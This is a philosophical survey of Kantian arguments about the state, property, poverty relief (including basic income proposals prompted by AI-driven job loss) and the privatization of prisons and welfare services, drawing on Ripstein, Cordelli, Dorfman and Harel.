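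Kant concludes that the rule must come from an omnilateral will, the united will of everyone subject to it, which a legislature expresses. If a law lets people acquire land by fencing it, Ada still acts on her own initiative when she puts up a fence, but she is using a power that everyone, including Ben, has conferred. The legislature may restrict this power, for example by setting aside nature reserves, but on Ripstein's reading it may not abolish the power, because people must be able to own things.

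### Why Ben needs assurance

Now suppose a law gives Ada the field and Ben the meadow behind it. Everyone knows the boundaries, but nobody enforces the law. Kant says that I have no obligation to leave other people's things alone unless they assure me that they will leave mine alone (6:256). If Ben keeps his goats off Ada's beans while she remains free to cut his hay, he is letting her treat what is his as available for her purposes. Accepting this would violate his duty of rightful honour, which is the duty not to make oneself a mere means for others.

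Hobbes worried that if one party kept a contract first, the other might then break it. Ripstein distinguishes this concern about prudence from Kant's problem, which is about what people may force each other to do. Even if Ada is completely reliable, Ben has no duty to assume that she is virtuous. He might leave her beans alone anyway, as a good neighbour, but she may not force him to restrict himself when nothing restricts her.

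An executive provides the assurance, mainly by guaranteeing a remedy. A right still holds after someone violates it, much as someone who was supposed to meet you at noon still has to turn up at 12:15. If Ada cuts Ben's hay, he remains entitled to the hay or its value, and the executive makes sure he gets it. The remedy covers even accidents that no threat could have prevented, such as a miner losing his bearings and following a coal seam under someone else's land. The prospect of having to pay also discourages deliberate violations, but Ripstein thinks this is secondary.

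The claim that people need a public authority to assure them of their rights is hard to believe of people who know each other well. If Ada hasn't touched Ben's hay in thirty years, he has better assurance than many police forces could give him. A Kantian will say that her record shows only what she has chosen so far, and that Ben's rights shouldn't depend on her continuing to choose it. But with a police force, his rights would still depend on officers continuing to choose to do their job.

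### Why they need a judge

Ripstein argues that people can always disagree in good faith about their rights, because a general rule doesn't settle how it applies to particular cases. A second rule about how to apply the first would need a third, and so on. Suppose Ada and her neighbor Ben have both read the law, and neither is trying to cheat the other. Ada may still think her field ends at an old ditch, while Ben thinks it ends at a row of poplars. Even if they happened to agree, their rights couldn't depend on that coincidence.

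On Ripstein's view, there may be no single correct boundary for Ada and Ben to find, because the law and the facts together may not determine one. They still need one, since each claims the right to keep the other off the same strip. If Ada's opinion settled the matter, Ben's rights would depend on her judgement. For the same reason, courts read contracts as a reasonable person would, not as one party privately understood them. The highest court has the last word because it has public authority to decide for everyone, even though its judges can be wrong.

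Ada and Ben could also toss a coin or ask an old friend to arbitrate, and there would be nothing wrong with that. But Kant regards such arrangements as voluntary, so either of them may withdraw when it stops suiting them, and the arrangement doesn't bind the family that moves in next year.

A critic can fairly object that an unclear boundary doesn't make ownership of the whole field unclear. The beans in the middle are on Ada's side of both the ditch and the poplars, so the need for a judge is no reason to deny that she owns them. For those beans, Kant has to rely on his claims that Ada can't bind Ben by herself and that Ben lacks assurance.

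Kant compares the work of the legislature, executive and court to practical reasoning. The law states the general rule, the executive provides the means of acting on it, and the verdict is the conclusion for a particular case. According to Ripstein, Kant separates these powers because officials who enforce whatever they like, without a law to follow, are just more private people imposing their choices on Ada and Ben. Montesquieu and Pettit want to separate them mainly so that nobody has too much of any of them.

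### Provisional right and the duty to leave the state of nature

Until there is a public authority, Ada has only a provisional right to the field. She may claim it in anticipation of a law that would confirm her claim. She may also defend it while standing on it, because Ben could remove her only by using force against her body. Once she goes home, she has no right to keep him off by force. Kant says people who feud in this condition do each other no wrong, but they "do wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in it (6:307).

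Kant's claim that people without a public authority do each other no wrong is hard to accept. Suppose Ada weeds her beans all summer, and in August Ben lets his goats eat them. Most people would say Ben had wronged her, and Locke could explain why. Kant can say that Ben behaved badly, since ethics may tell us to respect claims that nobody can enforce. But he has to deny that Ben violated any right that Ada was entitled to enforce.

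Ada may force Ben to join her under a public authority. Kant infers this (6:256) from his claim that it must be possible to own things. He also presents it as a new reading of three maxims from the Roman jurist Ulpian: live honourably, wrong nobody, and give each person what is theirs. Kant thinks the last is absurd as it stands, because you can't give people what they already have, so he changes it into a duty to enter a society in which each person can keep what is theirs. This duty applies only to people who can't avoid dealing with others.

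An anarchist will object that if Kant doesn't let Ada give Ben a duty by planting beans in the field, it is unclear how he can let her give Ben one by founding a court. Ripstein answers that forcing Ben into a rightful condition is consistent with his freedom, because it secures his rights too. This is a good answer to someone who refuses any court. It works less well against someone who would accept a court but not one with Ada's cousin as the judge, and many states began when somebody imposed a particular court by force.

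### An argument that doesn't start from property

Ripstein thinks people's rights over their own bodies are not provisional, because people don't have to do anything to acquire their bodies and can't part with them. But these rights are insecure without a state. If Ada and Ben met in the dark and each honestly believed the other was attacking, each would be entitled to fight back. An injured person also couldn't claim damages afterwards, because nobody would conclusively own anything to pay them with. Ripstein still thinks these problems can't justify a state by themselves. On his account, people may force each other into a state to secure property, and the state then needs authority over disputes about bodies as well.

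Pallikkathayil begins instead with rights over the body. People need these to have any rights at all, but they are partly unclear. If smoke from Ben's burning stubble drifts into Ada's bedroom, for example, reason alone can't determine how much smoke it takes to violate her rights. If Ben decided this alone, he would have a power over her that she didn't have over him, although they must start with the same rights. So they have to share the power to decide. They also need someone to judge particular fires, and some assurance that others will respect the rules. Pallikkathayil concludes that only a properly constituted state can meet these needs while treating them as equals.

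The argument doesn't use Kant's postulate about property, so Ebels-Duggan's objection to the postulate doesn't affect it. It implies that even people who wanted to own nothing would need a state. Ripstein thinks the basic difficulty is that one person can't give another a new duty, but Pallikkathayil thinks this is true only because people's rights are unclear and nobody has a better claim than anyone else to clarify them.

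The drawback is that bodies have much clearer boundaries than fields. Pallikkathayil's argument requires only that the boundaries of bodies be somewhat unclear, and they certainly are, but people might doubt that disputes about smoke and loud noises require a parliament. She could reply that a dispute about smoke is also a dispute about where Ben may light fires, and so about land.

### Locke's alternative, and whether angels would need a state

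According to Locke, Ada owns the field once she has mixed her labour with it. Ben then has a duty to keep off it, and Ada may enforce that duty herself. But Locke thinks people judge badly in their own disputes, so they have reason to set up a government to protect the rights they already have. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant objects that Locke's account makes property a relation between a person and a thing, when it is a relation between people's wills (6:268–269).

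This disagreement affects what a government may do. If Ada fully owned the field before there was a government, a law that redraws the boundary takes something from her. If her right was only provisional, the law may be settling for the first time how much of the field is hers. Locke's theory therefore gives owners a stronger defence against the legislature, including when it taxes them to support the poor.

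In *Domination and enforcement*, the political philosopher Daniel Guillery argues that freedom requires state enforcement only because people are imperfect. He takes the idea from James Madison, who wrote that if men were angels, they would need no government. Guillery imagines a stateless society of morally perfect people. They can have common rules and institutions for making and interpreting them, but everyone obeys voluntarily and nobody has a monopoly on force.

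Guillery argues mainly against Pettit, who claims that the weak in a society of perfect people would still depend on the goodwill of the strong. Guillery replies that a state wouldn't free them from this dependence. The state is stronger than any of its citizens, and if it turned on one, she could resist only with the help of many others. But in a society of perfect people, many others would also help her against a powerful neighbour.

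Guillery thinks much the same applies to the Kantian argument. Citizens depend on officials who could ignore the law. Other officials and citizens will usually stop them, but in Guillery's stateless society, perfect neighbours would stop a rule-breaker just as reliably. A Kantian might correctly answer that officials have no authority to ignore the law, but nobody in the stateless society has authority to ignore the common rules either.

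Guillery seems to be right about enforcement, but he doesn't question whether freedom requires common rules, and he thinks Kant's main argument is about rules. Even if Ada and Ben were morally perfect, they could disagree about the poplars. They would need a legislature to choose a rule and a court to apply it. Once the court had decided, they would both move their fences willingly, so it is hard to see why they would need a bailiff.

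### Whether the state is another master

A state can tell Ada what she may do with her field, and she can't stop it. Kolodny asks why this doesn't make the state her master. Thomas Simpson raises a similar problem about majorities, since the other citizens could always unite against her. In *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, Gregory (2023) rejects several familiar answers before trying to answer both objections on Kant's behalf.

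Ripstein holds that the state acts for a public purpose, which is to secure everyone's independence. But a kind slave owner might interfere with his slaves only to stop them from attacking each other, and they would still be slaves. Separating the powers of government doesn't end this dependence either, because a slave with three owners who must all agree is still a slave. Being able to vote isn't enough, since a single vote decides an election only if there is a tie. Gregory compares the voter to a slave whose master tosses a coin and promises to respect the slave's wishes if it lands on its edge.

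Gregory argues that Kant requires two kinds of unanimous agreement. The first is what Kant calls the original contract, which was never a historical event. It is the idea behind his test of whether a whole people could agree to a law. A law creating a hereditary ruling class would fail this test. The second is the actual agreement of the citizens who vote. At 6:314 Kant says that citizens are free in that they obey only laws they have consented to.

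Real citizens seldom all agree, so in "Theory and Practice" Kant says they must unanimously accept the principle of majority rule. Gregory treats this acceptance as part of the original contract, because a state that needed everyone's agreement for each law couldn't settle disputes. On this reading, a citizen who loses a vote has consented to letting a majority decide, though not to the law itself.

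Gregory says that a voter on the losing side is committed to majority rule simply as a rational member of a state, whether or not she realises it. But nobody asked her to agree to it, so her consent is only hypothetical. Gregory had rejected Ripstein's account because it relied on hypothetical consent.

Kolodny could also point out that a slave owner who always asked for his slaves' consent could stop asking at any time. Gregory replies that a state, unlike the slave owner, has no authority until its citizens consent. This is a good answer if the worry is about authority, but a state that has lost its authority may still have an army it can use to force its citizens to obey.

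Kantians might do better to deny that power alone makes someone a master. Gregory accepts that it does, because he treats Kantian freedom as a form of non-domination. But a Kantian can say that a master wrongs his slaves by claiming that their abilities are his to direct, and a court that decides where Ada's field ends makes no such claim about her. The slave owner who only keeps the peace is a harder case, because he doesn't use his slaves for purposes of his own. His position over them is wrong because he may give them orders and they may never give him any, but the same is true of a king who only keeps the peace.

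### Whether independence requires democracy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought a monarch could make laws in the people's name and still head a republic, provided that other people carried the laws out. He considered elected representatives the best arrangement but not the only acceptable one. He called direct democracy a despotism because "all" decide against a person who disagrees, even though that person is one of them (8:352).

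Some of his later remarks are more demanding. For example, he says at 6:346 that citizens must freely assent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. Scholars therefore disagree about how democratic he was. According to the same encyclopedia, Byrd and Hruschka think he advocated representative democracy, while Caranti thinks he limited democratic rule because he didn't want self-interest to work through it.

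Kant's rules about who may vote are hard to defend. He gives a wig-maker the vote because he sells a product that belongs to him, but not a barber, who sells only his labour. Kant admits it is difficult to say what makes someone their own master for this purpose. He gives the owner of a large estate only one vote, like any other owner. Barbers have to obey the laws as much as wig-makers do, and if Kant was afraid they would vote as their customers wished, a secret ballot would have been a better solution.

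Many present-day Kantians think that citizens must actually share in making the law. For Pallikkathayil, this follows because citizens start with the same rights, so even a public-spirited person may not simply start making laws. The people may still elect a parliament or even a single lawmaker, because these representatives get their special powers from everyone. *Kantian-Republicanism* (2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, also combines Kant's account of political authority with popular control.

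Kant argued that nobody may coerce the head of state, because whoever could do so would be the real head. This shows that someone must have the last word, but it doesn't rule out the people choosing who that is. Ada and Ben can't each have the last word about the boundary, but they can have it together. A king who settles the boundary for them doesn't meet Kant's standard of equality, since he binds them and they can't bind him. So the democratic Kantians seem to have the better argument, even on Kant's premises.

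An equal vote may still not protect Ada. Suppose a third household moves in and always votes with Ben. Ada has as much power to make law as either of them, but together they can vote to move the boundary a few yards into her beans every year. The original contract would rule out a law that singled her out by name, but it is less clear that it would rule out a general law about ditches and poplars, even if only her field had both.

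## Poverty: public support or private charity

A vote about ditches could take a few yards of beans from Ada, but a general law of property can leave someone with nothing. Suppose the law lets households acquire land by fencing it, and after two generations they have fenced all of it. Cora, whose parents sold their plot, owns nothing. Nobody has cheated her, but every place where she might sleep, dig or pick an apple belongs to someone who may tell her to leave.

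In a brief discussion of poverty (6:325–326), Kant says the government may tax the wealthy to support people who can't meet their most basic needs, because the wealthy owe their own existence to the commonwealth's protection. He wants the state to collect this money by compulsion rather than rely on voluntary gifts.

Kant's support for public poor relief is surprising, because he also says that right takes no account of other people's needs (6:230) and that nobody may enforce kindness. Some scholars conclude that he saw poor relief as a way to prevent unrest. Mikalsen (2025), in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, replies that Kant lists poor relief among the consequences of the civil union's nature (6:318). If so, a state owes support to its poor even when they are too weak to cause trouble.

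### A person with nowhere to stand

Ripstein starts with the extreme case in which private owners hold all the land. Cora, who owns none, has a body, so she has to be somewhere, and wherever she is, she needs an owner's permission. She can't pursue any purpose without it. Ripstein compares her position to that of a slave or serf, even if the owners are kind.

Property binds everyone only if an omnilateral will has authorised it. Ripstein argues that a people couldn't authorise a system that puts some of them in Cora's position, for the same reason that nobody can make a valid contract to become a slave. They could authorise private property only together with public support for anyone left with nothing. On this view, paying the tax for that support is a condition of owning anything, so the tax doesn't take something that was already fully the owner's.

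This explains how the state can have a duty to Cora that her neighbours don't. As private persons, they may ignore her hunger, just as the miller may refuse to lower his price. Cora's claim is against the state, and her neighbours' duty is to pay their taxes. The argument also explains why a system of property can wrong Cora when the customer who bought the last carton of milk wronged no one. The customer frustrated one plan, but the system can leave Cora unable to carry out any plan without permission. So Ripstein can object to the valley where one family owns all the land, even if its tenants are well fed, because when their leases end they have no right to be anywhere.

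Luke Davies, one of the critics Mikalsen answers, objects that being poor isn't the same as being landless. A landless person can't even use their own body without permission, but a poor person may freely use the little they have. The objection is stronger than it first looks, because if the district had public roads and a common, Cora could stand, walk and talk to people there without asking anyone and still starve.

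Mikalsen replies that the two cases needn't be alike in every respect. In both, state-enforced property law leaves someone unable to stay independent of the wealthy. This is convincing where the law keeps the person from food, as it does with Cora, who could have gathered apples before the fences went up. It is less convincing for an abandoned baby, who would have depended on other people's goodwill even if nobody had ever owned land. Yet Kant mentions foundling hospitals in this passage. To include the baby, Ripstein has to rely less on what property law takes away and more on what a whole people could agree to.

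### Why a generous donor isn't enough

Suppose a rich neighbour sends Cora enough money to live on every month, with no conditions. A Kantian will say that she still isn't independent, because the money comes only as long as he chooses to send it.

Cordelli uses donors of this kind to argue that Kantians understand dependence better than republicans do. A philanthropist only adds to the recipient's options, so Pettit's definition of domination doesn't seem to cover him, yet the recipient depends on the will of a private person who doesn't have to answer to her. Cordelli adds that ten donors would make it easier to escape an abusive one but would make no "categorical difference", because the recipient would still depend on private wills.

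A republican has a good answer about the single donor. Once Cora has rented a room relying on his payments, he can take that option away by stopping them, so she has reason to keep him happy. This answer doesn't cover the time before his first payment, when he had nothing to take away. But Pettit can say that the state had already failed Cora by then, since she lacked the resources to use her basic liberties and had good reason to defer to her neighbours rather than look them in the eye.

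Republicans also describe the case of the ten donors more naturally. If each would step in when another stopped paying, none of them has much power over Cora, and she needn't flatter any of them. Cordelli has to say that this makes no difference in kind to her freedom. Cora still has no right to the money. If all ten stopped at once, she could not sue them, whereas she could sue for a public pension. Parliament could abolish the pension, but she can vote in parliamentary elections, and parliament must be able to justify its laws to her as well as to her neighbours.

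Kant had a further reason to distrust charity. At 6:454 he says that those who have money to give mostly have it because an unjust government has favoured them, and that this favouritism also makes others need their help. He doubts that a rich man's help deserves to be called beneficence in these circumstances.

### How much the state owes

Some readers think Kant should have left the poor to charity. In *Kantian Individualism and Political Libertarianism* (2009), Otteson argues that Kant's own principles allow only a minimal state, which protects people from each other. Poor relief, he says, shields people from the results of their mistakes, so they don't learn from them. He also argues that it replaces taxpayers' judgement about whom to help with the state's, and so uses them as mere means to other people's ends. He doesn't think even a social contract could authorise this, because it would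 give the state open-ended powers over its members.

The argument about mistakes is weak against foundling hospitals, because babies haven't made any. Giving Cora money and letting her decide how to spend it isn't clearly paternalistic, either. The argument about taxpayers is more serious, but Otteson accepts taxes for courts and police, which also take money people might prefer to spend otherwise. He accepts them because everyone needs courts and police to be free, and Ripstein says the same about poor relief. They disagree mainly about whether poverty by itself makes someone unfree. Otteson thinks it does only if other people's injustice caused it, while Ripstein thinks the state becomes responsible when it keeps Cora off everyone's land.

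Ripstein and others who worked at Toronto, such as Ernest Weinrib, concentrate on rescuing people from destitution, though Ripstein also defends labour laws that protect workers from exploitation. According to Mikalsen, Holtman (2018) argues in *Kant on Civil Society and Welfare* that justice requires more than saving people from a beggar's life, because citizens must also be able to take part in making the law. That may require public education, housing and some redistribution of income.

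Mikalsen goes further and argues that a Kantian state should limit how much the richest people own. He cites studies of American politics which found that when rich and poor people want different policies, the preferences of the rich significantly affect the outcome, while those of the poor have little or no effect. If wealth brings influence over the law, citizens don't really make the law together.

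Using Kant to defend limits on wealth is awkward because he says that great inequality in possessions is consistent with the equality of subjects (8:291–292). Mikalsen responds by separating two standards. A state must give everyone legal access to the means of life to be legitimate at all. Once it is legitimate, the idea of the original contract requires its rulers to keep reforming it towards a true republic, and the limits on wealth are part of this second requirement. So people can be equal before the law in a very unequal society, even though its government is failing in its duty to reform.

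This is a reasonable way to reconcile the texts, but both standards raise problems. Many past governments guaranteed their poor nothing, and it is hard to believe that nobody living under them had a duty to obey their courts. And if great wealth is a problem because the rich can use it to buy laws, a state might restrict political donations and lobbying without limiting wealth itself. Mikalsen can answer that the rich have too many ways to use money in politics for such rules to stop them. That is probably true, but the case for limiting wealth then depends on how well other safeguards work.

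### Active and passive citizens

Kant denied the vote to women and to people who depend on others for a living. At 6:314–315 he calls them passive citizens and voters active citizens. His examples of passive citizens include apprentices, domestic servants, private tutors and a woodcutter hired to work in someone's yard. He also includes a blacksmith in India who takes his hammer and anvil to customers' houses to work on their iron. A European blacksmith who sells finished goods to the public is an active citizen, and so is a schoolteacher.

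Kant calls passive citizens "underlings of the commonwealth" because other people direct or protect them. Although he says that anyone must be able to work their way up to active citizenship, he doesn't explain how a woman could.

Poverty can't be the whole reason for these exclusions, since a fashionable tutor might earn more than a schoolteacher. Nicholas Vrousalis offers another explanation in *Kant on Citizenship and Poverty*, a short book Cambridge published online in February 2026. According to Erasmus School of Philosophy's *From Kant to Contemporary Justice*, he thinks citizens need "interdependent independence". They depend on each other's work, but each must be able to use their own productive powers without a private person's permission. An employee may therefore lack independence even if nobody is poor. Vrousalis would give workers independence instead of taking away their votes.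 That points towards economic democracy, and perhaps towards public planning of investment, so that owners of capital can't override what voters decide.

This fits Kant's examples well. It is less clear that every employee lacks independence in the sense of the innate right. Kant allows people to hire themselves out for definite work, and a porter who carries sacks on Tuesdays and can afford to quit doesn't seem to have a master. An employer has much more control over a porter who can't afford to quit, but a secure income would remove most of that control without changing who owns the firm. The argument about investment is harder to answer, because a secure income wouldn't stop owners from threatening to move their money abroad whenever parliament proposed a tax.

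In *The Promise and Limit of Kant's Theory of Justice*, Basevich (2022) objects that active citizens owe their independence partly to the people Kant excludes. A man has time for public affairs because his wife and servants cook, clean and look after his children. Basevich compares Kant's theory to a Roman aqueduct that can carry cars today only if somebody strengthens it first. In Basevich's view, a state that is serious about freedom can't have passive citizens.

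Basevich also thinks welfare payments are not enough, because they can meet people's needs without changing who works for whom. A successful white woman may escape housework by hiring an immigrant woman of colour, who then does housework in both her employer's home and her own. Basevich proposes a right to housing, cooperative ownership of workplaces and public provision of care. The right to housing fits Ripstein's argument best, since a person without a home needs someone else's permission to sleep. It also protects women who stay with violent partners for fear of becoming homeless. Cooperative ownership needs a further argument, such as the one Vrousalis gives.

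### Income for people without wages

Few people are in Cora's position where most can live on wages, but many more would be if AI systems did most of the work that employers now pay for. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites a count of 87,000 American job cuts attributed to AI between January and May 2026. That is a small part of the American workforce, and some employers may blame AI for cuts they made because sales were down. But what people without wages are owed doesn't depend on the current number of job cuts.

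The philosopher Jordan Pascoe, in *Kant in the 21st Century*, compares today's workers with the former serfs of Kant's time, who became day labourers and could no longer count on a lord to feed them. Many Americans get health insurance and a pension through an employer, so losing a job means losing more than wages. Pascoe notes that people who lived on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would count as independent on Kant's definition, because they would depend on the state and not on anybody's private will.

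Companies that profit from AI could also pay people voluntarily. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which has over 1,000 signatures, asks those who benefit from AI to share their gains and to campaign for a basic income. It argues that everyone should receive a dividend because AI was built on everyone's work. If so, people are owed the money and should not have to receive it as a gift. A company that gave Cora a monthly payment would be in the same position as her rich neighbour, and it could stop after a bad year. A binding contract would be better because she could enforce it, but the company would still choose whether to offer one and on what terms. The pledge makes most sense to a Kantian as a temporary measure until the law requires these payments.

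Several proposals would create a tax-funded legal entitlement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that a basic income may become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that Amodei also wants wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax.

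A negative income tax is closer than a basic income to what Kant wrote, because he wanted to support people who can't support themselves. He worried that some kinds of relief would turn poverty into a way for lazy people to make a living. Someone whom nobody will hire isn't lazy, but a basic income would also go to people who could easily find work. A Kantian can still prefer a basic income if officials would otherwise have to pry into people's lives to decide who deserves help.

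Other proposals would give people a share of what AI earns. Knight reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He favours public wealth funds that give citizens a stake, or "universal basic compute", which would give them a share of the computing power that AI runs on. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

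If Cora owns a share outright, she doesn't have to ask anyone for the income. But she might sell it in a bad month and end up with nothing again, and her children would need shares of their own. If the law forbids her to sell, the share is more like a pension that rises and falls with the companies' profits. As one shareholder among millions, she would also have almost no say in what the companies do. Computing power would be more like the wig-maker's tools, since she could use it to make something to sell, but she would need access to AI systems that other people control.

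Kant too considered whether a state should pay for poor relief by taxing property and trade or by setting up a fund and spending the interest. He preferred that each generation support its own poor from current taxes. That was sensible where thousands of landowners and merchants paid the taxes. If a handful of AI companies supplied most of a country's revenue, its parliament might be afraid to tax them, and everyone's legal entitlement would in practice depend on those companies. This is a more extreme form of Mikalsen's worry about wealth. A publicly owned fund with voting shares in the companies would give citizens some control over them as well as an income, so it looks safer than taxes alone. But it would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits.

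Pascoe asks who would clean up nuclear waste or look after people who can't look after themselves if these payments meant that everyone could afford to refuse. Employers might have to pay much more for such work, which would be good. But if only citizens received the payments, migrants might do the work because they had no other income. Pascoe also suggests a right to meaningful work, since Kant saw work as an expression of freedom. A right to be hired by a private employer would conflict with the employer's freedom to choose whom to work with, so the state would have to provide the work itself. It would then have to decide which work is meaningful, and people disagree about that almost as much as they do about happiness.

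## Handing public functions to private bodies

If Cora has a right to public support, somebody still has to decide whether she qualifies. A government can leave this to its own officials or pay a company to do it. Most arguments about such contracts concern results, such as whether the company costs less and treats people decently. But results can change, and the legal scholar Alexander Volokh points out in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) that anyone who opposes privatization because a study found bad results has to worry that the next study may find good ones.

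Some philosophers therefore ask more narrowly, usually about prisons, whether anything would be wrong with a private prison that treated its inmates exactly as well as a public one at the same cost.

### The Israeli judgment

The Israeli Supreme Court ruled against handing a prison to a private company in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009). In 2004 the Israeli parliament had passed a law providing for a single private prison near Beersheba, with room for 800 inmates. The human rights division of a law college challenged the law, together with a retired senior prison officer and, later, a prisoner. The company was due to have the prison ready for its first inmates by June 2009, but in March the court ordered that the prison must not open. In November eight of the nine justices voted to strike down the law.

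The government relied on an estimate that the company would run the prison for 20 to 25 per cent less than the state prison service. The law contained serious safeguards. The company's fee didn't depend on how many inmates it held, so it had little to gain by keeping them longer. State inspectors would supervise it, and only state officers could try inmates for breaking prison rules. But the company's guards could search inmates, use force on them and use firearms to stop an escape. The company could isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours, and its governor would advise the parole board on early release.

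Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, thought it reasonable to fear that a company would treat inmates worse, but nobody had proved it. She therefore decided the case on the assumption that treatment might be no worse. She argued that imprisonment takes away a person's liberty and that only an essential public interest can justify this, so it matters whether the jailer acts for the public interest or mainly for a private one. A company runs a prison for profit, which has nothing to do with why the inmates were sentenced. Beinisch concluded that its inmates suffer an additional violation of their liberty, even if their sentences and treatment are the same as in a public prison. She added that the company would violate their dignity by making them a means to its profit. Supervising the company would not remove these violations, because they resulted from who held the power.

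Edmond Levy, the only dissenter, replied that the state had only exchanged its powers for supervisory ones. He wanted to see how the prison worked before judging it.

Beinisch's remark about means and profit sounds Kantian, but profit can't be the whole problem. A baker who sells bread to a public prison also profits from imprisonment, and few people would say he wrongs the inmates. A religious charity that ran a prison at a loss to save souls would still be holding people for a purpose of its own.

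Volokh objects that the court relied on the supposed essence of each sector. A public guard may care only about his pay, while a former prison official who wants to do the job well may run the company. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, complains that the court assumed what profit-seeking organisations are like without looking for evidence. These are fair criticisms of what Beinisch says about motives, but they don't affect the separate opinion of Ayala Procaccia. She argued that the moral authority to imprison someone depends on the jailer being an organ of the state, which represents the people, and this argument would also rule out the charity.

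### Punishing in the citizens' name

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel have developed an argument like Procaccia's into a general theory. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), they argue that public institutions must make decisions that reflect the citizens' perspective, so that the citizens bear responsibility for those decisions. Many public and private bodies can act for people, but they argue that only public institutions can act in people's name.

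In *Inherently Public Goods* (2024), Dorfman and Harel argue that private bodies can't provide certain goods at all. Their main example is punishment, which they see as a way of condemning a crime. Suppose Ben catches a thief and locks him in a barn for exactly as long as a judge would have ordered. The thief loses as much liberty as he would in prison, but Ben has kidnapped him, not punished him. A court order would not be enough to make this punishment because, as they argued in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), a private person can do what the state orders without carrying out the state's act. On this view, a private prison provides no punishment, however well it treats people. They also argue that private bodies can't wage war for a state, at least when the state is defending itself.

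To explain why the state can't simply make Ben its agent, Dorfman and Harel distinguish two ways of being faithful to a task. Suppose a guard must decide whether an inmate who swore at him should lose a visit. If he shows fidelity by reason, he follows his own view of what the job requires, so even a wise decision is his own. Fidelity by deference requires him to put that view aside and decide as the state would.

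The state's instructions always leave gaps, so it may have no ready-made view about this inmate and this visit, and the guard can't telephone a minister each time. Dorfman and Harel therefore require a community of practice, in which officials work out together what the public interest demands of them. Politicians must also be able to step in, guide the practice and change its rules, which gives it what Dorfman and Harel call an integrative form. A guard who belongs to such a practice can act for the state even when he has to decide alone. For similar reasons, they think AI systems must not make certain public decisions.

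Cordelli objects that this argument depends on the disputed view that punishment is a message. If prisons exist instead to reform offenders, or to give them what they deserve, the argument gives no reason to think a private body can't do it. This is a serious limitation, since many people who dislike private prisons have never thought of a prison sentence as a message.

In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), Dorfman and Harel make a second argument, which doesn't depend on punishment. They say that privatizing trains, forests and tax offices weakens citizens' shared responsibility for what happens in them. They count this as a reason against privatization that other considerations may outweigh. Volokh replies with an imaginary country whose citizens distrust private prisons so much that they watch them more closely than they watched public ones. Legislators question the companies' directors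 constantly, and contractors who fail lose their contracts. It would be strange to say that these citizens had become detached from their prisons. Dorfman and Harel can answer that people have an additional reason to protest an injustice that officials commit in their name. That may be true, but whether this reason makes anyone more likely to protest is a question of fact.

### Cordelli's return to the state of nature

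Cordelli's argument in *The Privatized State* (2020) covers far more than punishment. It starts from Ada and Ben's problem with the field, which they needed a legislature to solve. But somebody also has to apply the law. If the law supports people seeking work, the caseworker who decides whether Cora is seeking work also decides what she is entitled to. If that decision rests on a merely private judgement, Cora is subject to the caseworker's unilateral will, just as Ben was subject to another person's before there was a state. Cordelli therefore describes the privatized state as a gradual return to the state of nature.

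Civil servants have discretion too, and Cordelli doesn't assume that they use it properly. She thinks someone acts in the people's name only if they have valid authority from the people, act intentionally, don't act for reasons that their role excludes, and keep within the task as the people understand it. Civil servants can meet these conditions if their training and working culture teach them to leave private purposes aside. Cordelli would also let juries of citizens, chosen by lot, veto regulations that ignore relevant interests.

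Contractors, she argues, usually fail the conditions about reasons and about the limits of the task. Her example is WorkOpts, a firm that provided welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least a tenth of them in jobs. Its parent company also required an 8 per cent profit, and as a result caseworkers spent much less time with each person. The managers formally did what the contracts required, but they also treated the profit target as a reason in deciding how to help people. A government office could not justify giving Cora less help by saying that shareholders wanted an 8 per cent profit.

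Cordelli's *The Wrong of Privatization* (2021), a chapter in a handbook edited by Dorfman and Harel, extends the argument to nonprofits and to work that involves no direct force. A charity that gave more of its caseworkers' time to people it hoped to convert would have the same fault as WorkOpts.

The philosopher Pietro Maffettone suggests that competition might solve the problem. If twenty firms assessed claims for benefits and Cora could choose among them, she might have more power over them than over a single government office. Cordelli replies that having many private assessors doesn't make any of them public, a point she also makes about people who depend on several donors. A simpler objection is that applicants would go to whichever firm had the lowest standards, and firms that competed for applicants would in effect rewrite the law on who qualifies.

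### Lawmakers who do the right thing for donors

Cordelli tests her claim about reasons with an imaginary case of corruption. Voters give lawmakers a mandate to pass a law that will put 1,000 people into jobs. Some wealthy donors promise the lawmakers future benefits for passing a law that happens to be identical to the one the voters want. The lawmakers pass it only because of the promise. It puts 1,000 people into jobs. Then the donors change their minds and give the lawmakers nothing.

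The case lacks most of what people usually dislike about corruption. The voters authorised the lawmakers and got the law they asked for, and the lawmakers gained nothing. Cordelli thinks the lawmakers still carried out the donors' will rather than the citizens'. If she is right, officials can follow their instructions exactly, with good results, and still fail to act in the people's name. She makes the same complaint about WorkOpts, which met its contractual targets.

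The political theorist Elena Icardi thinks this is too demanding, because lawmaking needn't dominate anyone if the process is general and reciprocal, whatever the lawmakers are thinking. On this view, the fault in Cordelli's case lies in the donors' promise, which broke the rules. Cordelli replies that the promise would have done no harm if the lawmakers had ignored it. She adds that even without a promise, the law would express a private judgement if the lawmakers based it on considerations that aren't public.

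This last claim is hard to accept. Suppose a lawmaker votes for the jobs law only to impress her father-in-law, who has no idea that she cares what he thinks. She may be a poor legislator, but the citizens aren't subject to her father-in-law's will. Cordelli allows that people with different motives can share a public goal, so she could say that this lawmaker still aims to create jobs. But the lawmakers who want the donors' favours may also aim to create jobs, as a way of earning those favours.

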